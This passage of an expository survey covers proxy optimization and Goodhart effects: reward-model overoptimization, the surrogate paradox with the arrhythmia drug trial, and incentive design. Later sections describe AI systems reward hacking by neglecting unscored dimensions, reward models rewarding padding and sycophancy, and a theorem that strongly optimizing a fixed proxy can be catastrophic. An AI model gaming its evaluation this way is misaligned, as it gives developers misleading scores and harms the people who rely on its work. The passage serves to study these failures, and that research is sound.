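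The paper tested this on a language model whose answers had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. An answer was correct only if it satisfied both, so giving half credit for one was an error in the proxy. When one constraint was much easier at first, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing rewards taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work. But in some unequal cases, half credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so the model's initial probability of satisfying each constraint doesn't fully predict which reward will work.

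The theory also improved the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often the reward model ranks answers correctly. The revised test ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, it was typically better at predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a developer can't use the test to decide how far to optimize.

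### How well gold models stand in for people

Most of the language-model results above measure the goal with another model. Let S be the gold model's score. The proxy's error then has two parts:

M − G = (M − S) + (S − G).

These experiments measure growth in the first part but not in the second, which is the gold model's own error. If optimization also increases S − G, the real goal peaks earlier or lower than the gold score. This could realistically happen because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, including the mistaken ones. In the riddle example, the gold model gave 0.55 to the best of 30,000 answers, which was about a pothole, and only 0.48 to "A sponge".

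Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what people label as good and what people want. Their gold model and proxies also shared an architecture. Aouad and colleagues avoided this by using different model families for the gold model and the proxies, but they too left tests with human preferences to future work.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a gold model trained on votes on stories that people had posted on Reddit, which gave it some basis in human judgment. But the proxies came from the same model family, and the paper acknowledges that part of their measured advantage could reflect preferences the models share rather than human preferences. It checked some of the results with a different judge, on 40 prompts in each of two settings, but that judge also belonged to the same family.

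The general shape of the curves is easier to trust than the numbers. A rise followed by a fall appeared with different gold models and with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues also saw similar curves when a model answered questions by browsing the web. The peak's location depends on the gold model's errors as well as the proxy's, so a developer who wants to stop optimizing at the predicted peak needs people to rate answers from before and after it.

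## Does it matter whether the metric causes the goal?

Whether the proxy M causes the goal G doesn't matter when an optimizer only selects among existing cases, but it matters a great deal when the optimizer intervenes to raise M. A school that admits pupils from homes full of books will get good readers, whatever the reason books and reading go together. A charity that delivers books to homes will create good readers only if the books themselves help. Even then, the charity can do harm if the way it delivers the books separately damages reading.

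A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct cause as an arrow. As Fronsdal explains, a structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a random term. An intervention replaces one of these equations. If the charity brings every home to exactly 200 books, the equation for the number of books becomes "books = 200" and the other equations stay the same. Selection discards cases without changing any of the equations.

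### The same data from three causal structures

Let M be the number of books in a pupil's home and G the pupil's reading ability, both measured from their averages in suitable units. In one model, the parents' interest in reading, Z, causes both:

M = Z + e and G = Z + u,

where Z, e and u are independent standard Gaussians. The covariance of M and G is 1 and the variance of M is 2, so the regression slope is 0.5. Pupils with M = m have an average reading ability of 0.5m.

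In another model the books cause the ability, so that G = 0.5M + noise. In a third, good readers ask for books, so that M = 0.5G + noise. If the cause has a variance of 2 and the noise a variance of 1.5, all three models give M and G the same joint distribution. No amount of data on books and reading alone could show which model is right.

Selecting the top 1% of homes by M gives an average M of 3.77. The table compares this selection with setting M to 3.77 in every home.

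| Causal structure | Gain in G from selecting | Gain in G from setting M |
|---|---|---|
| Z causes both M and G | 1.88 | 0 |
| M causes G | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| G causes M | 1.88 | 0 |

A correlation is therefore enough for selection, within the limits described in earlier sections, but not for manipulation. When setting M has no effect on G, the mean error grows by the full 3.77 that the proxy gains.

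Guarantees based on density ratios remove this problem only if the ratio covers everything that determines the goal, not just the proxy. Suppose the charity delivers books until the distribution of books per home matches that of the top 1%. No number of books becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. But some combinations of many books and uninterested parents become far more than 100 times as likely, and in this example reading depends on the parents' interest.

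When G causes M, M can still reliably show which actions work. If every available action changes M only by changing G, M can't improve unless G does. For example, a thermometer shows whether a treatment is reducing a patient's fever, as long as nobody cools the thermometer directly. Fronsdal calls it tampering when the optimizer changes the causal links between proxy and goal, and treats links that change for outside reasons as a separate mechanism.

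### The surrogate paradox

Now suppose that M really does cause G, and that an action A (1 if someone takes it, 0 if not) raises M by 1. The goal is

G = 0.5M − A.

The action raises M, and M raises G, but the action lowers G by 0.5. For example, the charity might persuade a town to fund the books with money that used to pay a reading teacher. An experiment that changed only the number of books would correctly show that books help, but it would not measure the effect of losing the teacher.

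Medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a proxy for the outcome that patients care about. A trial that measures blood pressure can be smaller and shorter than one that waits for heart attacks. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true outcome, but the treatment's overall effect on the true outcome is negative. The paper showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets several of the criteria that statisticians had proposed for a good one.

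The paradox can also make a good treatment look bad. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) includes a case where a treatment lowers a beneficial surrogate but improves the outcome. Anyone who rejects every change that lowers the metric would reject that treatment.

### Prentice's criterion

In the earlier work discussed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), researchers had mostly described surrogates in terms of correlation and biological plausibility. Prentice set a stricter requirement that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

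He turned this into two working conditions. The surrogate must carry some information about the true outcome, and among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment. With a single measurement in place of a history, the second condition is

P(G | M, A) = P(G | M).

If it holds, the average outcome under each treatment is

E[G | A] = Σ P(m | A) · E[G | M = m].

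The treatment appears only in P(m | A), so a treatment that doesn't change the distribution of M can't change the average outcome. The action with G = 0.5M − A fails the condition, because at any given M, G is 1 point lower with the action than without it.

Prentice used the example of mammography trials, in which a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer might stand in for death from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that all other breast cancers carry very little risk of death, but strict enough that a woman's risk after an advanced diagnosis doesn't depend on whether she had been screened. These requirements conflict, and there may be no definition that meets both.

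Meeting the criterion doesn't ensure that a higher average M means a higher average G. In the earlier example with G = √M, G depends only on M and always rises with it. Yet the gamble between 0 and 110 had a higher average M than the safe action and a lower average G.

The criterion can also hold when M has no effect on G. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reviews the objection that comparing patients who happen to have the same M isn't equivalent to controlling M by experiment, because M and G may share causes.

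This can happen in the earlier model, where parents' interest causes both books and reading, and the books themselves have no effect. Suppose a program delivers 1 unit of books to each home and also sends a tutor, who raises reading ability by 0.5. A home in the program with m books would otherwise have had m − 1, so its pupil's expected ability is 0.5(m − 1) without the tutor and 0.5m with one. A pupil outside the program with m books also has an expected ability of 0.5m, so Prentice's condition holds exactly, even though the tutor causes all of the improvement. A cheaper program with the same books and no tutor would raise M just as much without improving reading ability.

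### How the paradox arises

In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) studied a version of the paradox that requires only a positive correlation between surrogate and outcome, not a positive effect. He showed that this version can arise only if at least one of the following is present.

One is a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, opposite to its effect through the surrogate. The loss of the reading teacher is an example.

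A surrogate can also fail because of confounding, meaning that it and the outcome share a cause. Suppose fitter people train more, so that training is M = Z + e, where Z is fitness and e is independent noise with the same variance, and health is G = 2Z − 0.5M. In ordinary data, each extra unit of training goes with 0.5 more health on average, because fitness raises both. But a coach who makes everybody train 1 unit more lowers their health by 0.5.

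The paradox can also arise because the treatment raises the surrogate in the wrong people. For example, a drug might raise the surrogate by 1 unit in the 80% of patients whose health it doesn't affect, and lower it by 1 unit in the other 20%, for whom each unit adds 2 points of health. On average, the drug raises the surrogate by 0.6 units and each unit adds 0.4 points of health, but the drug lowers average health by 0.4 points.

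If all three are absent, a positive effect on the surrogate can't come with a negative effect on the outcome. Their absence is hard to check because doing so requires knowing about hidden common causes and how individual patients would have responded to a treatment they didn't get.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that researchers can compare with trial data, and credits them to Parast and colleagues (2024):

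- In each group of the trial, higher values of M go with higher values of G.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of M upward, so that for every level, at least as large a share of treated patients exceeds it.
- At any given M, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

Writing 1 for the treated group and 0 for the untreated group, the proof is short:

E₁[G] = Σ P₁(m)·E₁[G | m] ≥ Σ P₁(m)·E₀[G | m] ≥ Σ P₀(m)·E₀[G | m] = E₀[G].

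The first inequality uses the condition on patients with the same M. The second uses the other two conditions, since moving probability to higher values of M can't lower the average of something that rises with M. The √M gamble fails the condition on the whole distribution because it gives half the cases an M of 0.

These conditions do not require M to cause G. The table applies them to actions that each raise M by 1. For each action, the slope of G on M in ordinary data is 0.5, so the change in G is 0.5 plus the difference in G between treated and untreated cases with the same M.

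| Action | Difference in G at the same M | Change in G |
|---|---|---|
| Raises Z, which causes both M and G | +0.5 | +1 |
| Raises M, which has no effect on G | −0.5 | 0 |
| Raises M, which causes G | 0 | +0.5 |
| Raises M, which causes G, but does direct harm (G = 0.5M − A) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Raises M, which harms G but shares a cause with it (G = 2Z − 0.5M) | −1 | −0.5 |

The bottom two rows have the same numbers, but the shortfall comes from direct harm in one and confounding in the other. A trial of the action would measure the same shortfall in both without revealing its cause. The size of the shortfall is what matters when deciding whether to take the action. In the top row, Prentice's criterion fails because the action helps more than M indicates, but M still gets the direction of the effect right. The criterion is therefore stricter than necessary for predicting direction.

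A treatment can have a positive average effect and still harm some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never hurts anyone, and the treatment still harms some people. A drug that lowers everyone's blood pressure but causes a severe allergic reaction in a few patients would be an example. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Ma and colleagues derived sharp bounds in 2021 on the proportion of people who can be harmed despite a favorable surrogate.

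### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Suppressing these beats with drugs therefore seemed a promising way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on survivors who had at least six premature beats per hour but few or no symptoms.

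The researchers first tested whether a drug could suppress each patient's arrhythmia. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and one of the drugs had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo and followed them for an average of 10 months. They stopped the encainide and flecainide parts early because too many patients taking the drugs had died. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the death counts from the final analysis.

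| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, preliminary | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, preliminary | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the final count, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Failure to move the proxy is unlikely to explain these deaths, because only patients whose arrhythmia the drugs had suppressed could enter this part of the trial. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the preliminary estimate was that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

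The trial doesn't show whether premature beats cause sudden death. They might, and the drugs might have done other damage that outweighed the benefit of suppressing them. Or the beats might only be a sign of a damaged heart, so suppressing them did no good and the drugs did harm. Only the first possibility is a surrogate paradox as Chen and colleagues define it, but both fit VanderWeele's version.

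Whether a stronger effect on the proxy could make up for such harm depends on how the harm grows. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses surrogates for survival, compares a risk of lethal toxicity that is independent of the surrogate with one that rises in proportion to the benefit. Suppose each unit of improvement in the surrogate adds 0.5 to a drug's benefit. If toxicity subtracts a fixed 0.2, any drug that improves the surrogate by more than 0.4 does more good than harm. If toxicity subtracts 0.5 per unit of improvement, no drug does.

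### Reward models that ignore length and style

In reward models for chatbots, the length of an answer can play the same role as the books. Careful writers tend to write longer and more accurate answers, so a reward model trained on people's preferences can learn to reward length. A chatbot trained on that reward can then learn to pad its answers, which makes them longer but no more accurate.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because it would contain the same correlation. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a larger dataset may make reward hacking worse. They want a reward model to have counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer would get the same score if an irrelevant feature, such as its length, had been different and everything that doesn't depend on that feature had stayed the same.

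It is hard to cut a 100-word answer to 50 words without changing anything but its length, so Wang and colleagues instead sort answers into bins by length and, during training, penalize differences in the distribution of scores between bins. This penalty makes scores statistically independent of length. They acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, so a model can satisfy it and still respond to length.

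Independence isn't even necessary if the irrelevant feature and quality are connected in some other way, and one of the paper's own experiments shows why. To test for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, the experiment added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in 20%. A reward model that relied only on this phrase would choose correctly 80% of the time. An ideal reward model would ignore the phrase and give every preferred answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0. Its scores would still average 0.8 for answers with the phrase and 0.2 for those without, so the penalty would count against it. Equalizing the averages would require taking 0.6 points from every answer with the phrase, which would bias the model against agreement.

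Wang and colleagues also tried a version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This version seems the better choice here because the ideal reward model has no penalty under it. They report that their approach reduced sycophancy, length bias and two other biases. But the designer still has to name each feature in advance and decide that it is irrelevant. Length, for example, sometimes matters because some questions need a long answer.

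*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that doesn't require a list of irrelevant features. Crome assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the question and a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance. A language model proposes these attributes, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. Each rewrite is paired with its original for training, and the better answer in each pair is known.

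Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so training on these pairs alone could still teach the reward model to favor length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore match other pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model should give no credit for other differences between them, such as length.

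Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. (The paper's introduction gives the average improvement as up to 4.5%.) Best-of-n with Crome also chose consistently better answers than best-of-n with the baseline reward models as n increased. However, the method relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. If the language model leaves out an attribute that matters, the reward model gets no special training to notice that attribute. The ties teach the reward model to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant, but it may not do so when the answers address the question.

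*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's internal representation of an answer into causal and non-causal parts. For mathematics answers, the model's average reward barely changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. The test used only preferred answers, which is sensible because their quality probably varies less. But it compared different answers of different lengths, and didn't lengthen any answer to see whether its score changed.

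Such edits test a reward model more directly. Srivastava and colleagues mention a method by Reber and colleagues that uses corrected rewrites to estimate how much an attribute of an answer affects its score. A reward model that passed this test for length could still have other faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that fixing a single bias redirects optimization pressure. This fits the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, since a reward that ignores length is still hackable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal.

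### Testing the action

The most direct way to find out whether an action that raises M also raises G is to randomize the action and measure G. The charity could run its book program in a randomly chosen half of the towns that want it and test children's reading in all of those towns a year later. Because the choice is random, parents' interest in reading should be about the same in both groups. The difference in average reading ability is then an estimate of the program's whole effect, including any effect of losing a teacher. To test a reward model, a developer could randomly assign users to the version of the chatbot from before or after training on that model, and have people check the accuracy of both versions' answers.

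Randomizing the metric alone would show whether it causes the goal, but not whether a particular way of raising it has side effects. It may also be impossible, as with an arrhythmia, which nobody can suppress without a drug or procedure that may have its own side effects.

If the trial measures M as well as G, researchers can also check the conditions that rule out the paradox by comparing treated and untreated cases with the same M. This check can justify using M alone when the charity takes the same program to new towns, if the relationship between M and G is the same there. It doesn't help with the original decision, because the trial has already measured the effect on G.

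The result doesn't carry over to a different action that raises M by the same amount. The program with the tutor would pass all these checks, and the program without the tutor would still fail to improve reading. Prentice therefore defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. He wrote that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. In the arrhythmia trial, the deaths on encainide and flecainide didn't establish whether moricizine was safe, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers went on to compare moricizine separately with placebo. The result also doesn't carry over to a much larger dose of a tested drug, which is in effect a new action.

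Trials of many actions can help predict the effect of a new one. Suppose that across dozens of past drugs, the effect on G was on average half the effect on M, with Gaussian variation around that line (standard deviation 0.3). A new drug that raises M by 1 would then be expected to raise G by 0.5, with about a 5% chance of lowering it. Choosing between drugs by their effect on M is then a form of selection, with drugs in place of pupils, so a correlation between the two effects is enough.

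That 5% applies only if the new drug resembles the old ones. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* cites work by Hsiao and colleagues on how far the assumptions linking one study to the next can fail before the paradox appears, but someone still has to judge how far they might fail. This is especially difficult when an optimizer searches for whatever raises M most, because it may find actions unlike any in the trials. People who change their behavior to raise their own scores may also find such actions.

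## What changes when those being scored respond to the score?

When people know how they will be scored, their response depends on how hard each kind of work is for them. Rewarding measured work advances the goal only if the extra measured work contributes more to it than the unmeasured work it displaces would have.

Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into material that a standardized test covers and effort a₂ into things it doesn't cover, such as curiosity and writing. The school pays her b for each unit of a₁, so the proxy is M = a₁. The goal is G = a₁ + g·a₂, where g is the value of untested work relative to tested work. Her efforts cost her

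½(a₁² + a₂²) + c·a₁·a₂.

The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two efforts compete. Extra test preparation makes other teaching more tiring unless c = 0. The teacher also cares about her pupils, so each unit of either effort is worth v to her even without pay.

She increases each effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings her:

a₁ + c·a₂ = v + b and a₂ + c·a₁ = v.

Solving these equations gives

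a₁ = v/(1 + c) + b/(1 − c²) and a₂ = v/(1 + c) − cb/(1 − c²).

Each extra unit of reward therefore adds 1/(1 − c²) to tested work and takes c/(1 − c²) from untested work. As long as both efforts are positive, the goal changes at the rate

dG/db = (1 − gc)/(1 − c²).

With c = 0, a stronger reward always raises the goal, no matter how important the untested work is. With c = 0.5 and g = 3, the goal falls from the first unit of reward onward. The table uses c = 0.5 and v = 3.

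| Reward b | Tested work a₁ | Untested work a₂ | Goal if g = 3 | Goal if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The teacher gives up untested work entirely in both of the last two columns, but this lowers the goal only when g = 3. In that case, as b goes from 0 to 3, the proxy rises by 4 points while the error, −3a₂, rises by 6.

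Once untested work reaches zero, there is none left to displace, so the goal rises again and returns to its starting value of 8 when b = 5. If effort costs and the goal are in the same units, the teacher then needs 14 points of pay to be as well off as she was with no reward.

### How strong the incentive should be

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a general version of this problem. Their employer chooses the reward that maximizes the value of the work minus the agent's costs, which include the risk of pay that depends on a noisy measure. Applied to the teacher, their formula gives

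b = (1 − gc) / [1 + rσ²(1 − c²)],

where r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. Noise weakens the best incentive but doesn't change its sign. With c = 0.5 and g = 3, the best reward is −0.5 even if the test measures a₁ perfectly. A negative reward won't work if the teacher can lower the scores at no cost to herself, and in that case the best incentive is none at all.

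The two kinds of work can also help each other, in which case c is negative. With c = −0.5, g = 3 and a perfect measure, the best reward is 2.5, above the 1 point that a unit of tested work is worth directly.

When c = 1, the agent cares only about total effort, and any positive reward draws all of it to the measured task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a renovation contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed wage is the best linear contract, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do some work without incentives and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

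They also advise employers to separate the tasks where possible. One worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another should do the rest. (A school could hire separate teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking.)

Another solution is to give the agent a stake in the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. They attribute the difference to franchisees also owning the restaurant's long-term value, which gives them a reason not to run it down to raise this year's sales. The comparison fits the theory but doesn't test it, since people who buy franchises may differ from people who take salaried jobs.

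Chaigneau (2026) argues that firms should hire managers who care more than the firm does about what is hard to measure, so that the firm can strongly reward what is measurable. The two-effort model can't show this benefit, because the teacher's own motives raise the goal's starting value but don't affect the rate at which it changes, (1 − gc)/(1 − c²). The benefit would appear if untested work had diminishing returns, since a teacher who did a lot of it could then do a little less with little loss.

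### The angle between the measure and the goal

In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, explain that Baker measures distortion by an angle θ between two arrows. One arrow, f, lists how much each action adds to the goal, and the other, h, lists how much it adds to the measure. If the efforts don't compete in the agent's costs, the best reward is

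b = |f|·|h|·cos θ / (|h|² + rσ²),

where |f| and |h| are the lengths of the arrows. The best incentive gets weaker as the angle grows, but it stays positive up to 90°.

For an agent who doesn't mind risk and has no motive besides pay, the best reward achieves cos²θ of the surplus that a perfectly aligned measure would allow, where θ is the angle between the goal and test arrows. With g = 3, the arrows are (1, 3) for the goal and (1, 0) for the test, so θ is 72° and the share is only 10%. Rewarding test results still does more good than harm if c = 0.

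When efforts compete, this angle can be misleading. With c = 0.5 it is still 72°, but the goal falls as the reward rises. The angle then has to be adjusted because more of one effort makes the other harder. The adjusted angle is 101°, and an adjusted angle above 90° means that the reward lowers the goal.

One response to a distorted measure is to keep collecting it without tying pay to it. Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss Baker's example of a school system that tests its pupils but doesn't use the scores to motivate teachers. They point out that teachers may still teach to the test, because good scores can make them look talented and lead to higher salaries later. Removing the bonus therefore doesn't eliminate the incentive to raise scores. In some cases it is better to pay more for a distorted measure. If the hope of promotion already leads employees to put effort into work of little value, a bonus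 for something else can redirect that effort.

### Scores that make honest effort worthwhile

An evaluator with several measures can sometimes make honest effort the best strategy, even if each measure alone favors gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student graded on a test and homework. Studying improves both scores, while cheating on the test or copying the homework improves only one.

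In their example, an hour of studying adds 2 to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Suppose for simplicity that scores rise in proportion to effort. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying raises the grade most whenever the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of it.

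Suitable weights exist if replacing an hour of studying with gaming, without lowering either score, takes more than an hour. Here it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so they do exist. If cheating and copying each added 5 points per hour, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and the student could use the other 12 to raise the scores further. No grading rule that rewards higher scores could then induce any studying. The teacher would have to make gaming less productive, for example by supervising the test. If supervision cut cheating to 3 points per hour, the replacement would take 64 minutes and suitable weights would exist again.

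Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds in general. If no combination of other actions can match the desired effort on every measure while using less effort in total, a weighted sum of the measures can induce it. Otherwise, no rule under which higher measurements never lower the score can induce it. More complicated formulas of this kind therefore can't induce any effort that a weighted sum can't. Whether suitable weights exist doesn't depend on how quickly returns diminish or how much effort the agent has, though the weights themselves do.

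The theorem assumes that the agent responds optimally and that the evaluator knows how each action affects each measure. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the measures.

### Why designing a good score requires causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator also has to know which efforts deserve encouragement. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that this knowledge is causal and that no one can reliably design incentives without it. They define the improvement a score induces as the average value of the goal after people respond to the score, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the score incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, it incentivizes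 gaming.

Their example is a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. As with books and reading ability, contributing more might not make applicants better engineers, and data on contributions and skill alone may not show whether it does.

Basing the score only on causes of the goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the goal and the goal causes Z. The score depends only on Z, which has no effect on the goal. People can change both X and Z, and the score raises the goal if changing them together takes less effort than changing Z alone. This is like the two-effort model with a negative c. For instance, if an employer judges applicants by their portfolios, and learning to program makes it easier to produce a good one, some applicants will learn to program, even though having a portfolio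 doesn't improve their skills.

Miller and colleagues' main theorem is about a hypothetical procedure that takes any data distribution and any set of costs, and either finds a score that induces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. They show that such a procedure could also be used to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. Suppose two variables, V and W, have a direct causal link in an unknown direction. We can run the procedure with W as the goal and with costs that let people change V freely but nothing else. If V causes W, some score induces improvement, so the procedure will find one. If W causes V, changing V can't affect W, so the procedure must report that none exists. Running it once for each link therefore gives all the directions.

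The proof assumes that the variables are bounded and that whenever one variable causes another, some way of setting the cause raises the effect's average. Observational data generally don't determine the direction of every causal arrow, so no procedure that uses only such data can always succeed. Miller and colleagues stress that experiments can supply the missing information, so this isn't a hardness result as such.

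An evaluator can check one score without the whole graph. The improvement is the effect of exposing people to the score, so a randomized trial like the one for the book program can measure it. The software company could announce its rule in some randomly chosen regions and later compare engineers' skill there with engineers' skill in the other regions.

### Does neglecting unscored work cause net harm?

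Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to AI systems. The quality of an AI system's work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system has a fixed budget of effort. Quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, and the developer's goal is a weighted sum of the qualities with positive weights wᵢ. The system behaves as if its own weights were

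λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for scored dimensions and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others.

Here rᵢ is the positive weight that the evaluation gives to dimension i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the developer's goal, drives behavior. Wang and Huang prove that no unscored dimension then receives more effort than it would in the best allocation of the same budget, and that each receives strictly less if both allocations give every dimension some effort.

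For example, suppose two dimensions are each worth 1 per unit of quality, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 100. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the system spends 80 on that dimension and 20 on the other. The goal value is then 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

This loss is measured against the best possible allocation, not against what the system did before anyone scored it, so it isn't the same as net harm. The theorem applies whether or not scoring causes net harm. Suppose the system previously put 25 units of effort into each dimension, for a goal value of 10. Scoring then raises the goal value by 3.4, although the unscored dimension loses 5 units of effort. If the system previously put 49 units into each, for a goal value of 14, the same scoring does cause net harm.

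Wang and Huang also claim that the goal always ends up strictly below its best value. This is false when the best allocation puts no effort into the unscored dimension. Suppose quality is log(1 + effort), the scored dimension is worth 10, the other is worth 1, and the budget is 5. The best allocation and the system's own choice both put everything into the scored dimension, so the goal reaches its best value.

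Wang and Huang describe their assumptions as undeniable and say the result holds for any training method, but their formula for the system's weights is a substantial assumption. It rules out a system that gives unscored dimensions more weight than the developer does, which is the kind of agent Chaigneau advises firms to hire. The result also weakens if effort on a scored dimension improves an unscored one, as they acknowledge.

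To predict which dimensions will get too little effort, they divide the system's weight on each dimension by the developer's. They state that, when all dimensions have the same returns to effort, a scored dimension gets too little whenever this ratio is below 1. That can't be right in general, because the ratio has to be low compared with those of the other dimensions. In the square-root example, lowering r to 0.8 brings the ratio down to 0.9, but the scored dimension still gets 76 units, more than the ideal 50.

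Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as AI systems use more tools, because developers have to check how the tools work together as well as how each one works alone. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools have 55 dimensions and 100 tools have 5,050. An evaluation that checks five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. They conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound, but falling coverage alone doesn't establish this, because the unchecked interactions could matter very little in total, or one of them could matter more than everything else.

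## Must a capable enough optimizer of a fixed proxy cause a disaster?

A capable enough optimizer of a fixed proxy doesn't have to cause a disaster. Under certain assumptions, though, it does much worse on average than a system that acts at random, unless the proxy contains a huge amount of information about what people want.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this for objectives that score only outcomes, which it calls consequentialist. A developer can use such an objective to reward an AI system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, for example by how closely they match what a person would do.

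In this model, the designer is uncertain about both the goal G and the environment, which determines where each policy leads. The designer fixes the proxy M first. The optimizer then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average M.

### Why acting at random can be safer

The contemporary value is the highest average G we can achieve by choosing a policy without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm.

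The primordial value is the highest average G that results from fully optimizing a proxy that contains no such information, like an untrained reward model. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the whole world to get a high score from that model, which would probably be terrible for people.

For example, suppose there are 100 policies. Ninety lead to the same safe outcome, worth 1, and each of the other ten leads to a different bad outcome, worth 0. A policy chosen at random has an average goal value of 0.9. If we instead give each of the 11 outcomes a random score and choose the highest, the average falls to 0.09, because only one of the 11 outcomes is safe.

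This doesn't contradict the earlier result that selection can't lower the average goal value when error is independent of the goal. That result requires independence across the draws from the reference distribution. Here 90 policies share one outcome, and therefore one error.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average goal value is below a threshold V†. They allow any threshold from an "uninformed level" u up to the contemporary value. The level u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of G under the same optimization.

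### How much information a safe proxy needs

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an optimizer that knows the environment can produce it. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, after averaging each outcome's attainability over the environments the designer considers possible. If the optimizer's average goal value is at least V†, then

information in M about G ≥ d(V†‖u) / p,

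where d is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables, this time in bits:

d(a‖b) = a·log₂(a/b) + (1 − a)·log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

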